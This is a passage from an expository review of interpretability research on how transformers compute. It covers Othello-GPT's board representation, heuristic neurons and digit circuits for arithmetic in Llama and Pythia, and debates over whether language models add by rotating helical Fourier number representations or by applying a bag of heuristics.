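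An independent project found less support for simple rules. In a bachelor's thesis written up as *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) looked for neurons that flip discs, each responding to a certain number of trapped discs in a certain direction. Many neurons seemed to match. Maar then ablated all neurons except those whose rules applied to the current move, and checked whether the model still flipped the right discs. In most layers, keeping those neurons worked no better than ablating all of them. Maar called this "mild evidence" against the claim that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but warned that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code might contain a bug.

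Maar also found a more uniform mechanism in the attention heads. They appear to copy the colour of each disc from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This could carry an approximate board forward and correct some errors. A simplified version of the mechanism matched the real attention layers on the colour of 82% of discs, so this account is a rough description at best.

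### Whether a tidier algorithm would fit

In the comments on the 2024 post, one reader objected that a transformer can't track the board the way an obvious Othello program would, by updating the previous board after each move. At each position, a layer can only use what earlier layers have computed there and at previous positions. If the board after move 19 is complete in layer 5, the computation for move 20 can use it in layer 6 at the earliest, and the computation for move 21 can use that result in layer 7, the last layer. The model therefore has to work from unfinished boards, and in Othello-GPT "unfinished" seems to mean "probably true based on heuristics, but not necessarily true".

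The reader also doubted that general rules would save much. The network would have to apply even a shared rule separately to each square in a single pass, so learning separate rules may be just as efficient. One respondent agreed that the model's method was plausibly close to the best its architecture allows. If so, Othello-GPT is poor evidence that training tends to produce heuristics rather than algorithms, since the network could not have implemented the obvious algorithm.

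Theory supports part of this objection. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarizes two known limits. Under a standard conjecture, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track certain kinds of state over arbitrarily long inputs. Trained models also learn shortcuts that fail on inputs longer than those they trained on. These limits don't rule out an exact method for Othello, because a game lasts at most 60 moves.

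A simple parallel algorithm does fit some tasks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow the order of a set of objects through a series of swaps. The models learned something close to an associative scan, which merges neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then repeatedly merges the results, so 64 swaps take six rounds. Some models combined this algorithm with a heuristic, first using a simple cue to narrow down the options. Swaps can be merged this way because two swaps produce the same rearrangement whatever the starting order. But the discs an Othello move flips depend on the board, so there is no obvious way to merge two moves without knowing the board.

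Lin and colleagues were also cautious because the model seems much too large for its task. A model of the same size can learn chess, which has vastly more possible games, so Othello-GPT has plenty of capacity to memorize heuristics. They suggested that a smaller model might have to learn real algorithms. Reducing the size alone may not be enough, because Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that even a model with one layer and one attention head can play Othello, and such a model has even less capacity for step-by-step computation. A narrow network with many layers would be a better test, and one commenter proposed training one on less data to see whether it would grok.

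### Using the board for new tasks

A model that has learned the board as a general concept should be able to use that concept for more than predicting moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalizes from a little new data. They trained a somewhat larger, 12-layer transformer on Othello, then gave it 100 examples in which each board had a random label, 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves that led to the same board always had the same label. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured how consistently the model gave the same answer for the same board and how consistently it distinguished different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also tested how well the model learned to answer real questions about the board.

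| Test | Trained on Othello first | Not trained on Othello first |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for the same board | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Different boards kept apart | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Which colour has more discs | 95.6% correct | 75.4% correct |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 96.5% correct | 85.5% correct |

Learning Othello first helped with the questions about discs but did not improve either consistency score, although the model's top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time. A possible explanation is that the model encodes individual squares well enough to count discs but doesn't treat two move sequences that reach the same board as equivalent. Even with 99% accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be correct only about half the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53) if the errors were independent.

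Vafa and colleagues found that the model was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. This suggests that its generalization depends partly on what matters for predicting the next move. Recurrent networks, which can carry a fully computed board from one move to the next, also scored low, so the transformer's architecture is probably not the whole explanation.

Training data and design can still change what a model learns. Cao and colleagues recount earlier work in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games often failed to treat identical boards as the same state, while the version trained on random games did not have this problem. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits, which it learned to predict almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law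 for each sample of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed this failure to the training set-up. When they gave a transformer continuous coordinates, added noise during training and limited its attention to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. With a longer attention window, it instead fitted an ellipse to the planet's whole path.

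## Heuristic neurons for arithmetic in language models

Unlike the modular addition networks and Othello-GPT, which were each trained on a narrow task, language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues studied what method they learn, using four open models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) with no extra training on arithmetic.

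Every prompt had the same four-token form as "226 − 68 =". The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and the researchers dropped any prompt whose answer would not fit into one token. The model therefore had to produce the whole answer in a single pass, without writing down any steps. Division ignored the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 was 11. Accuracy varied a great deal:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
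| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The older models look better at division than they are because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. To find the mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that a model answered correctly, and they did most of the detailed analysis on Llama3-8B.

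### The path to the answer

Only a few attention heads matter. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed twenty, and its circuit still had the lowest faithfulness (0.90, against 0.96 to 0.98 for the others). Three heads contribute to all four operations, copying information to the equals sign from the first number, the operator and the second number respectively.

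By then, the first MLP has added some features to each number separately. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and a third for numbers ending in 8.

The MLPs in the second half of the network build the answer at the equals sign. Each has roughly 14,000 neurons, but Nikankin and colleagues could replace the activations of all but 200 (about 1.5%) with their averages and still get high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons per operator across 16 layers. The four operators' sets only partly overlap, and on average two operators share 54% of the neurons in their combined sets.

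### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron, the researchers mapped how strongly it fires on every pair of numbers and checked which number tokens its fixed vector promotes. They found two kinds of heuristic. A direct heuristic, such as the neuron for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, fires on a pattern that involves both numbers, and its vector promotes the answers that fit the pattern. An indirect heuristic fires on a feature of one number, and its vector often supplies information to later layers instead of promoting plausible answers. For example, one such neuron fires on additions that contain a small number, but the tokens it promotes most are 922, 169 and 322.

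By looking through these maps, Nikankin and colleagues arrived at five types of heuristic:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | addition results from 240 to 270 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | subtraction results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | the digits of a number or the result fit a template | addition results with a 6 in the tens place |
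| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | subtractions such as 75 − 75, where it promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers (division only) | results of 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, the rule "the result is between 150 and 180" covers 4,216 of the subtractions with numbers up to 300. For each neuron, the program selected the 4,216 subtractions in which the neuron most strongly promotes the correct answer, and counted how many of them the rule covers. If the rule covered at least 60% of them (2,530 subtractions), the neuron counted as an instance of the rule. One neuron could match several rules. In total, 91% of the top neurons for each operator matched at least one.

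That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the threshold is lenient for broad rules. A neuron that fired at random would score only about 0.09 on the range rule above, but about 0.5 on "the first number is even", which covers half of all prompts. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same method to three Llama 3 models. For every operation except division, they could label 94–100% of the neurons that also handle the same calculations in word problems and code. This replicates the finding, but with the same lenient threshold.

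### How the votes add up to 158

The range neuron for 150 to 180 is real, and it fires on 226 − 68. The other two rules in this table, including the one about the last digit, are invented examples of types that the researchers found. All the sizes are also invented, including the 1.0 that the range neuron is assumed to add to the logit of each number in its range.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
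|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 168 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 178 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 155 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 188 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

In the real model, many more neurons take part, and they promote results less evenly. The neuron for addition results from 240 to 270, for example, promotes 254 and 255 most strongly. Range rules can also overlap. A second rule for results between 130 and 160 would favour 158 over 168 and 178 even without a rule about remainders.

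The classification identifies what each neuron responds to, but not how the neuron detects it. A neuron can fire for results between 150 and 180 only if its input already contains a rough estimate of the difference, and a remainder rule needs even more precise information about the result. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that some heuristics rely on the Fourier features that other researchers have found in models performing addition, and regard those features as one part of a larger mechanism.

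### Removing the heuristics

If the heuristics produce the answers, removing one should mainly lower accuracy on the prompts it covers. The researchers set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that fit, from 95% to 66%. It fell less on the others, so general damage from switching off neurons doesn't explain the whole loss.

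Two things limited the drop. Some neurons don't fire on some of the prompts their rule covers, so removing them has no effect on those prompts. Other heuristics also still support the correct answer. In the example above, the model would still answer 158 without the remainder rule if a second range rule supported that answer.

The second experiment therefore removed several heuristics together. For each prompt, Nikankin and colleagues listed every heuristic that should apply, given the two numbers and the correct result, and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. In all four models, this reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. This is the study's best evidence, because the researchers could predict from a sum alone which neurons it depends on.

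Finding heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B doesn't fully rule out a general algorithm, because the neurons of a modular addition network also look like separate rules even though one formula describes them all. Nobody has found such a formula for Llama3-8B's neurons, and the model gets 16% of the tested multiplications wrong. Both facts favour a bag of heuristics, but a formula could still exist if nobody has looked for it in the right way.

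### Why some answers are wrong

A bag of heuristics could fail on an arithmetic prompt because too few heuristics apply, or because those that apply give the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, which is evidence against the first explanation. But their total contribution to the correct answer's logit was smaller on those prompts.

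A vote can be weak because a neuron doesn't fire on a sum that its rule covers, or because its fixed vector gives the correct token little weight. If the neurons for the remainder rule in the example didn't fire, 158 would tie with 168 and 178, and a small contribution from elsewhere in the model could make it answer 168.

The measured difference was slight, though, and the comparison counted only the support for the correct answer. A model can give a wrong answer even when the correct one has plenty of support, if another has more.

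### How the heuristics form during training

Pythia's developers published snapshots of the model from throughout its training, so researchers can check when the heuristics appeared. Nikankin and colleagues examined a snapshot every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristics built up gradually, with more of the final neurons already in their final role at each later snapshot. Earlier snapshots also contained heuristic neurons that later dropped out, but the ones that remained to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed at each snapshot.

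The researchers also checked whether a different mechanism did the arithmetic early in training, as memorization does before a network groks. At every training snapshot, they again removed 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the prompt, and accuracy fell close to zero each time. They therefore found no sign of a competing mechanism. They concluded that the model learns simple heuristics early and then reinforces them, and that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture.

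This history covers only one weak model, Pythia-6.9B, which got just 4% of the subtractions right even at the end of training. The removal tests used only sums that the model could do. The history also leaves out the first 23,000 steps, about 16% of training, when the model could have switched from memorized answers to heuristics.

### Separate circuits for each digit

Nikankin and colleagues name two main limits of their work. First, people chose the categories, so a neuron that follows an unfamiliar rule may appear to follow none. The 9% of neurons that matched no rule had patterns the researchers couldn't identify by eye. Second, all four models read a number like 226 as one token, but column arithmetic needs separate digits. Models that read digits one by one might use another method.

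Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found more order in the same kind of model in *Modular Arithmetic*. They grouped neurons by their sensitivity to each digit position. For example, the sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units place. A neuron that responds similarly to these sums, but differently to sums with other units digits, probably helps to produce the units digit of the result. The researchers used three-digit sums without carries to keep the positions independent.

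They tested the groups by patching. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the main prompt, they replaced only the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573.

| Model, on addition | Units digit switched | Tens digit switched | Hundreds digit switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
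| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The table gives the share of sums in which the intended digit changed and the other two stayed the same. In each test, the intended answer gained more probability than any other combination of digits from the two results, but it gained less than the original answer lost. Patching the units group in Llama3-8B, for example, raised the intended answer's probability by 31 percentage points and lowered the original answer's by 79. So the patch favoured the right digit but often failed to produce the intended answer, especially in the largest model. The groups are also large. Together they contained about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama3-8B, whereas 1.5% were enough in the earlier study.

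The three digit circuits handle carries differently from column addition. Baeumel and colleagues patched the units neurons in 347 + 231 with activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. Column addition would add the carry to the tens and give 582. Instead, the output moved mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit. The tens neurons evidently don't depend on a carry from the units neurons, and the researchers suspect that a separate mechanism handles carries.

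Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may partly be fragments of the digit circuits. In a small exploratory check, they found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. This idea fits many of the rules, but not all of them. Whether a result is divisible by 8 depends on its last three digits, so a neuron for multiples of 8 does not belong to any single digit's circuit.

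They also examined Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, and found a different arrangement. When the model writes the first digit of a three-digit answer, a large hundreds circuit runs through to the last layer, a tens circuit is prominent for only a few layers, and there is no units circuit. The model can compute the remaining digits in later passes. Tokenization therefore changes the task the network has to solve, as Nikankin and colleagues suspected.

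Carry errors were also common when Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most errors were of two kinds. In one, the model shifts one of the numbers by a few places, as if adding 5,555,550 instead of 555,555. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Together, these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

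The carrying errors appeared to be independent of one another. If each close call goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n close calls comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We can expect about four close calls in a 20-digit sum and nineteen in a 100-digit sum, so with p = 1% the probabilities are 96% and 83%. A model that only estimates whether a column reaches 10 would fail in just these cases. But Bie and colleagues studied outputs, and a long answer takes many passes through the model, so their results can't confirm that the neurons work this way.

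### Why transformers fail to learn multiplication

Multiplication is harder than addition because each digit of the answer depends on more of the input. Take 47 × 86. The units column contains 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4. The tens column contains 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, plus the 4, so write 4 and carry 8. The last column contains 4 × 8 = 32, plus the 8, which is 40. The answer is 4,042. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, then

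column total tₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1,

and the digit to write is the remainder of tₖ on division by 10. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, directly or through carries.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model wrote each answer digit by digit, from right to left. About 81% of its digits were correct, but only around 1% of its complete answers were. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one early, and the third from the right later, but never learned the other four. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

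Yet a two-layer network of the same design reached 100% with a different training method, called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the written steps of the calculation. The researchers then removed eight tokens of these steps after every pass through the data, until only the question and the answer were left. In the trained network, each first-layer attention head attends to a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier position. Heads in the second layer then collect the stored information needed to compute the next digit.

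So the architecture can hold a working method, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Bai and colleagues describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights cannot improve, because it never learned to connect the middle digits to distant parts of the input. To test this, they added a second training goal, which rewarded two attention heads for carrying the column total tₖ at each step:

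total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average squared error in the column totals),

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. Without any written steps, the two-layer network now got 99% of the products right. Both remedies depend on people who already know how to multiply. The experiment also doesn't establish that the failed network used a bag of heuristics, because the researchers tested which connections it lacked and did not catalogue the rules it had learned.

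Current language models can multiply much longer numbers. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. But models in such tests may work through intermediate steps before answering, whereas Bai and colleagues' network had to begin its answer immediately.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the distant connections come from writing the problem as one line of text. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei arranged binary numbers on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network that repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network made no errors in a test on multiplying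 4,096-bit numbers. A transformer on the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids.

The small network had a lot of help, because the grid already contained the product of every pair of digits and the training data gave the correct next state for each step. Wei's result still shows that the general algorithm is compact and that a network can learn it given a suitable format and architecture.

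Format can make a large difference to transformers too. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication without any written steps. It got 1% of the products right when the digits were next to each other, but 89% in its best run when there was a space between adjacent digits. Two other runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. This is plausibly because the network can use the space before each digit to prepare that digit, without having to represent anything else at that position.

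At these positions, the network encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. Satariyan and colleagues took pairs of problems that had different carries into one column but nearly always the same sum of products in it, and copied the vector at the space from one problem to the other. In up to 84% of cases, the fourth digit from the right changed to the one implied by the other problem's carry. The effect was only partial for some other columns, and the test can't distinguish a stored carry from a stored column total. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as they would be if the carry were slightly wrong.

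Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between their result and the heuristics in pretrained models, because those models never had to learn carries systematically and had no separate position for them. They trained their own network on a million multiplications, chosen so that problems with many carries came up often.

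## Addition by rotating number representations

Nikankin and colleagues found bags of heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in the same two models and in Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that all three use a form of the Clock, the algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition. Either one team is wrong, or both are describing the same mechanism differently.

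### Rough size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that language models add with waves. They took GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded like "Put together 15 and 93". It then solved 99.7% of the sums they had kept out of training.

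Converting each layer's output into logits for the possible answers showed that some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to 108, the correct answer. Other layers raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers.

Both patterns are waves along the number line. A slow wave has a broad peak, so it can indicate only the rough size of the answer. A fast wave of period 2 sharply separates even from odd numbers, but peaks at every even number. When the model adds the slow and fast waves, 108 gets the highest logit. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

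To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

So the MLPs mostly supply the rough size, and attention supplies much of the exact remainder. The model's errors are consistent with this. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from attention instead led to errors of less than 6.

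The model learned these features from ordinary text. The same network trained only on sums, from random weights, had no high-frequency features, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it was given number vectors copied from a model trained on text.

Nikankin and colleagues object that GPT-2-XL had extra training on arithmetic, which could have changed its method. But Zhou and colleagues also found the waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no such training, only four solved examples in the prompt.

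### A number as a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave their models no extra training either. They tested them on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and their prompt for GPT-J included an instruction to output only a number. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these sums, compared with 23% in the heuristics study, where the sums were larger and the prompt had no instruction.

They propose that the residual stream at the token for a number a is approximately

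helix(a) = C × B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The first entry, a itself, places the number on a straight line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, and the period (2, 5, 10 or 100) is how far you can count before returning to the same point. C is a matrix of fitted weights that gives each of the nine entries its own direction in the residual stream. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers call the version with four circles a generalized helix.

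To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle and drop any full turns:

| Number | Line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 54° |
| 93 | 93 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 334.8° |
| Sum | 108 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 28.8° |

The angles in the last row match both 108 and 8, because all four circles repeat every 100. The model needs the line, or some other measure of size, to distinguish the two.

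The line alone would not be accurate enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and got an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right over 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a tiny error gives the wrong number, whereas they are far apart on the small circles.

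The main causal test used pairs of sums that differ only in the first number, such as 15 + 93 and 40 + 93. The researchers ran the second sum, replaced the vector for 40 with the helix formula's version of 15, and measured how much the logit of 108 rose. For comparison they patched in the real vector for 15, a version that kept only the nine directions in which number vectors vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and a nine-term polynomial. They repeated this on five other tasks. The table shows the rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer:

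| Task | Real vector | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, without remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

PCA is a strong baseline because it can use any nine directions, while the helix is restricted to a fixed formula. The helix still does better on addition and subtraction, but it does worse on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and, narrowly, on the equation. Solving the equation requires no arithmetic, since x equals a, so the helix must miss part of what the model stores about a number.

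The evidence for addition is good. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the circles a little differently, with one for each decimal digit. Their probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe for the whole value on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. The two descriptions are close, since 93 lies 93/100 of the way around a circle of period 100 and 9/10 of the way around a circle for the tens digit.

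Levy and Geva also tried to change digits by moving the model's representation of a number to the opposite side of a digit's circle. Doing this to the tens digit in "375 + 0 =" should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in only 10–15% of cases, though about half of its answers were close. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably also has other information about the number.

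### Four steps in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark divide its work on a sum into four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into logits for the answer.

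Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry a and b to the last token, five mainly send the finished sum to the output, and four do some of both. The MLPs do most of the computation. In layers 14–18, the helix for a + b describes their output better and better, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, they increasingly change the logits directly.

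The researchers also examined single neurons. When they kept the 4,587 most important ones, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. They then modelled the input to each of these neurons as

N(a, b) = sum over t = a, b and a + b of [ cₜ × t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 of cₜ,ₜ′ × cos(2π(t − d)/T) ],

where cₜ is the weight of the straight line, cₜ,ₜ′ is the weight of each wave and d sets where that wave peaks. Patching in the modelled values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

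This shows that the neurons are largely periodic, but it is weaker evidence for a single algorithm. The formula's 27 parameters are fitted separately for each neuron, so a good fit does not establish that the neurons' peaks are spread evenly around each circle, as they are in the small modular addition networks.

### How the two angles combine

The biggest gap is in the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices for a and b go into the MLPs and the helix for a + b comes out, but not how the MLPs compute it. They suspect that the MLPs use the same cosine identity as the Clock, which requires multiplying a feature of a by a feature of b, but they could not isolate this multiplication in the model. The Pizza algorithm shows that even a one-layer network can combine angles in another way.

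The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B. It represents the input numbers as helices, but the helix for a + b describes its last token much less well than in the other two models. In their Alignment Forum summary, Kantamneni and Tegmark say that language models likely use several algorithms together, and suggest that Llama's gated MLPs make other methods easier to learn. In a gated MLP, each neuron computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them.

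Such a neuron could multiply a feature of one number by a feature of the other. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, in a small group of neurons that the model uses for both plain sums and questions about dates and times. For a question such as "what time is it four hours after 18:00", one neuron's first value responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and its second value responds when the number of added hours leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. The evidence is less clear for plain sums, because both values of every neuron in the group respond to both numbers.

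Feucht and colleagues also traced how the neurons' outputs combine. Neurons with the same period write vectors that lie in the plane of one circle, and the sum of these vectors points to the answer's position on that circle. For 18 + 4, the summed output of the period-5 neurons points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

The researchers then tried to change the model's answer by moving the sum to a new position on all the circles. This worked on average, but only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal. They therefore call their story "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the study.

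### Whether the two accounts conflict

A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 8 is a heuristic when viewed alone, but it may also be part of a period-10 circle. For example, a model could have ten neurons, one for each last digit d. If the sum is s, the neuron for d fires with strength cos(36° × (s − d)), or not at all when this is negative. It then adds its strength times cos(36° × (c − d)) to the logit of each candidate answer c.

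For 15 + 93, the neuron for 8 fires at strength 1, those for 7 and 9 at 0.81, and those for 6 and 0 at 0.31. The other five are silent. Adding up all the votes gives each candidate a logit of

2.5 × cos(36° × (s − c)).

This is 2.5 times the Clock's score on a circle of period 10. Candidates ending in 8 get 2.5, those ending in 7 or 9 get 2.0, and those ending in 3 get −2.5. A researcher could correctly label all ten neurons as last-digit heuristics and miss that together they compute a rotation.

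If the model rotates circles, neurons with the same period should together cover their circle evenly and write to the same circle they read from. A bag of heuristics gives no reason to expect this coordination. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. This favours rotation, at least for that layer.

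Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe are harder to explain with circles. A circle of period 100 can't distinguish results from 150 to 180 from results from 50 to 80, because both ranges have the same angles. A neuron that fires only in the higher range must also use some measure of size. The multi-result neurons for division look even more like separate rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the heuristics study found neurons in Llama3-8B unlike those they saw in GPT-J.

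Ablation has not shown whether models add by rotating number representations or by applying heuristics. When Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers. Losing either the period-2 circle or a heuristic about even numbers would have this effect.

The models' errors are only slightly more informative. If a model adds using a helix, its most likely wrong answers should be off by 10, because they share the correct answer's position on the three smaller circles and are only 36° away on the largest. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always off by a multiple of 10 when they got one of the tested sums wrong. But a bag of heuristics with strong last-digit rules and weak range rules would make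 the same mistakes.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against missed carries as the cause. They suspect that the model builds the right helix and then converts it to the wrong answer. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in Llama 3.2 3B, where a probe could read the correct result from an earlier layer in 94% of wrong divisions and 57% of wrong subtractions. Removing any one of three suspect layers reduced the division errors by 27–64%. Errors in sums of several numbers may have a different cause. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes them to noise in a carry that the model represents as a continuous quantity.

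A better test would be to turn the point for a by 36° on the period-10 circle, adjust the other circles to match, and try many values of b. The answer should rise by one for every b if the model rotates circles, but the effect should depend on which rules apply to each sum if the model uses unrelated rules. Levy and Geva made similar edits, but only in sums that added 0.

On present evidence, many of the last-digit and remainder heuristics are probably parts of circular number representations, while some of the range rules and irregular patterns may be separate. GPT-J looks most like a model that runs a general algorithm imprecisely, and Llama looks more like a mixture of a general algorithm and separate heuristics.

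### Why different models learn the same circles

Number representations are very similar across models. Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number vectors. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such similarity can be superficial, so it doesn't establish that the models have learned to do arithmetic the same way.

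Researchers found strong waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in much older word vectors, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. These waves can arise without arithmetic. The count has them because some numbers, such as round ones, are more common than others.

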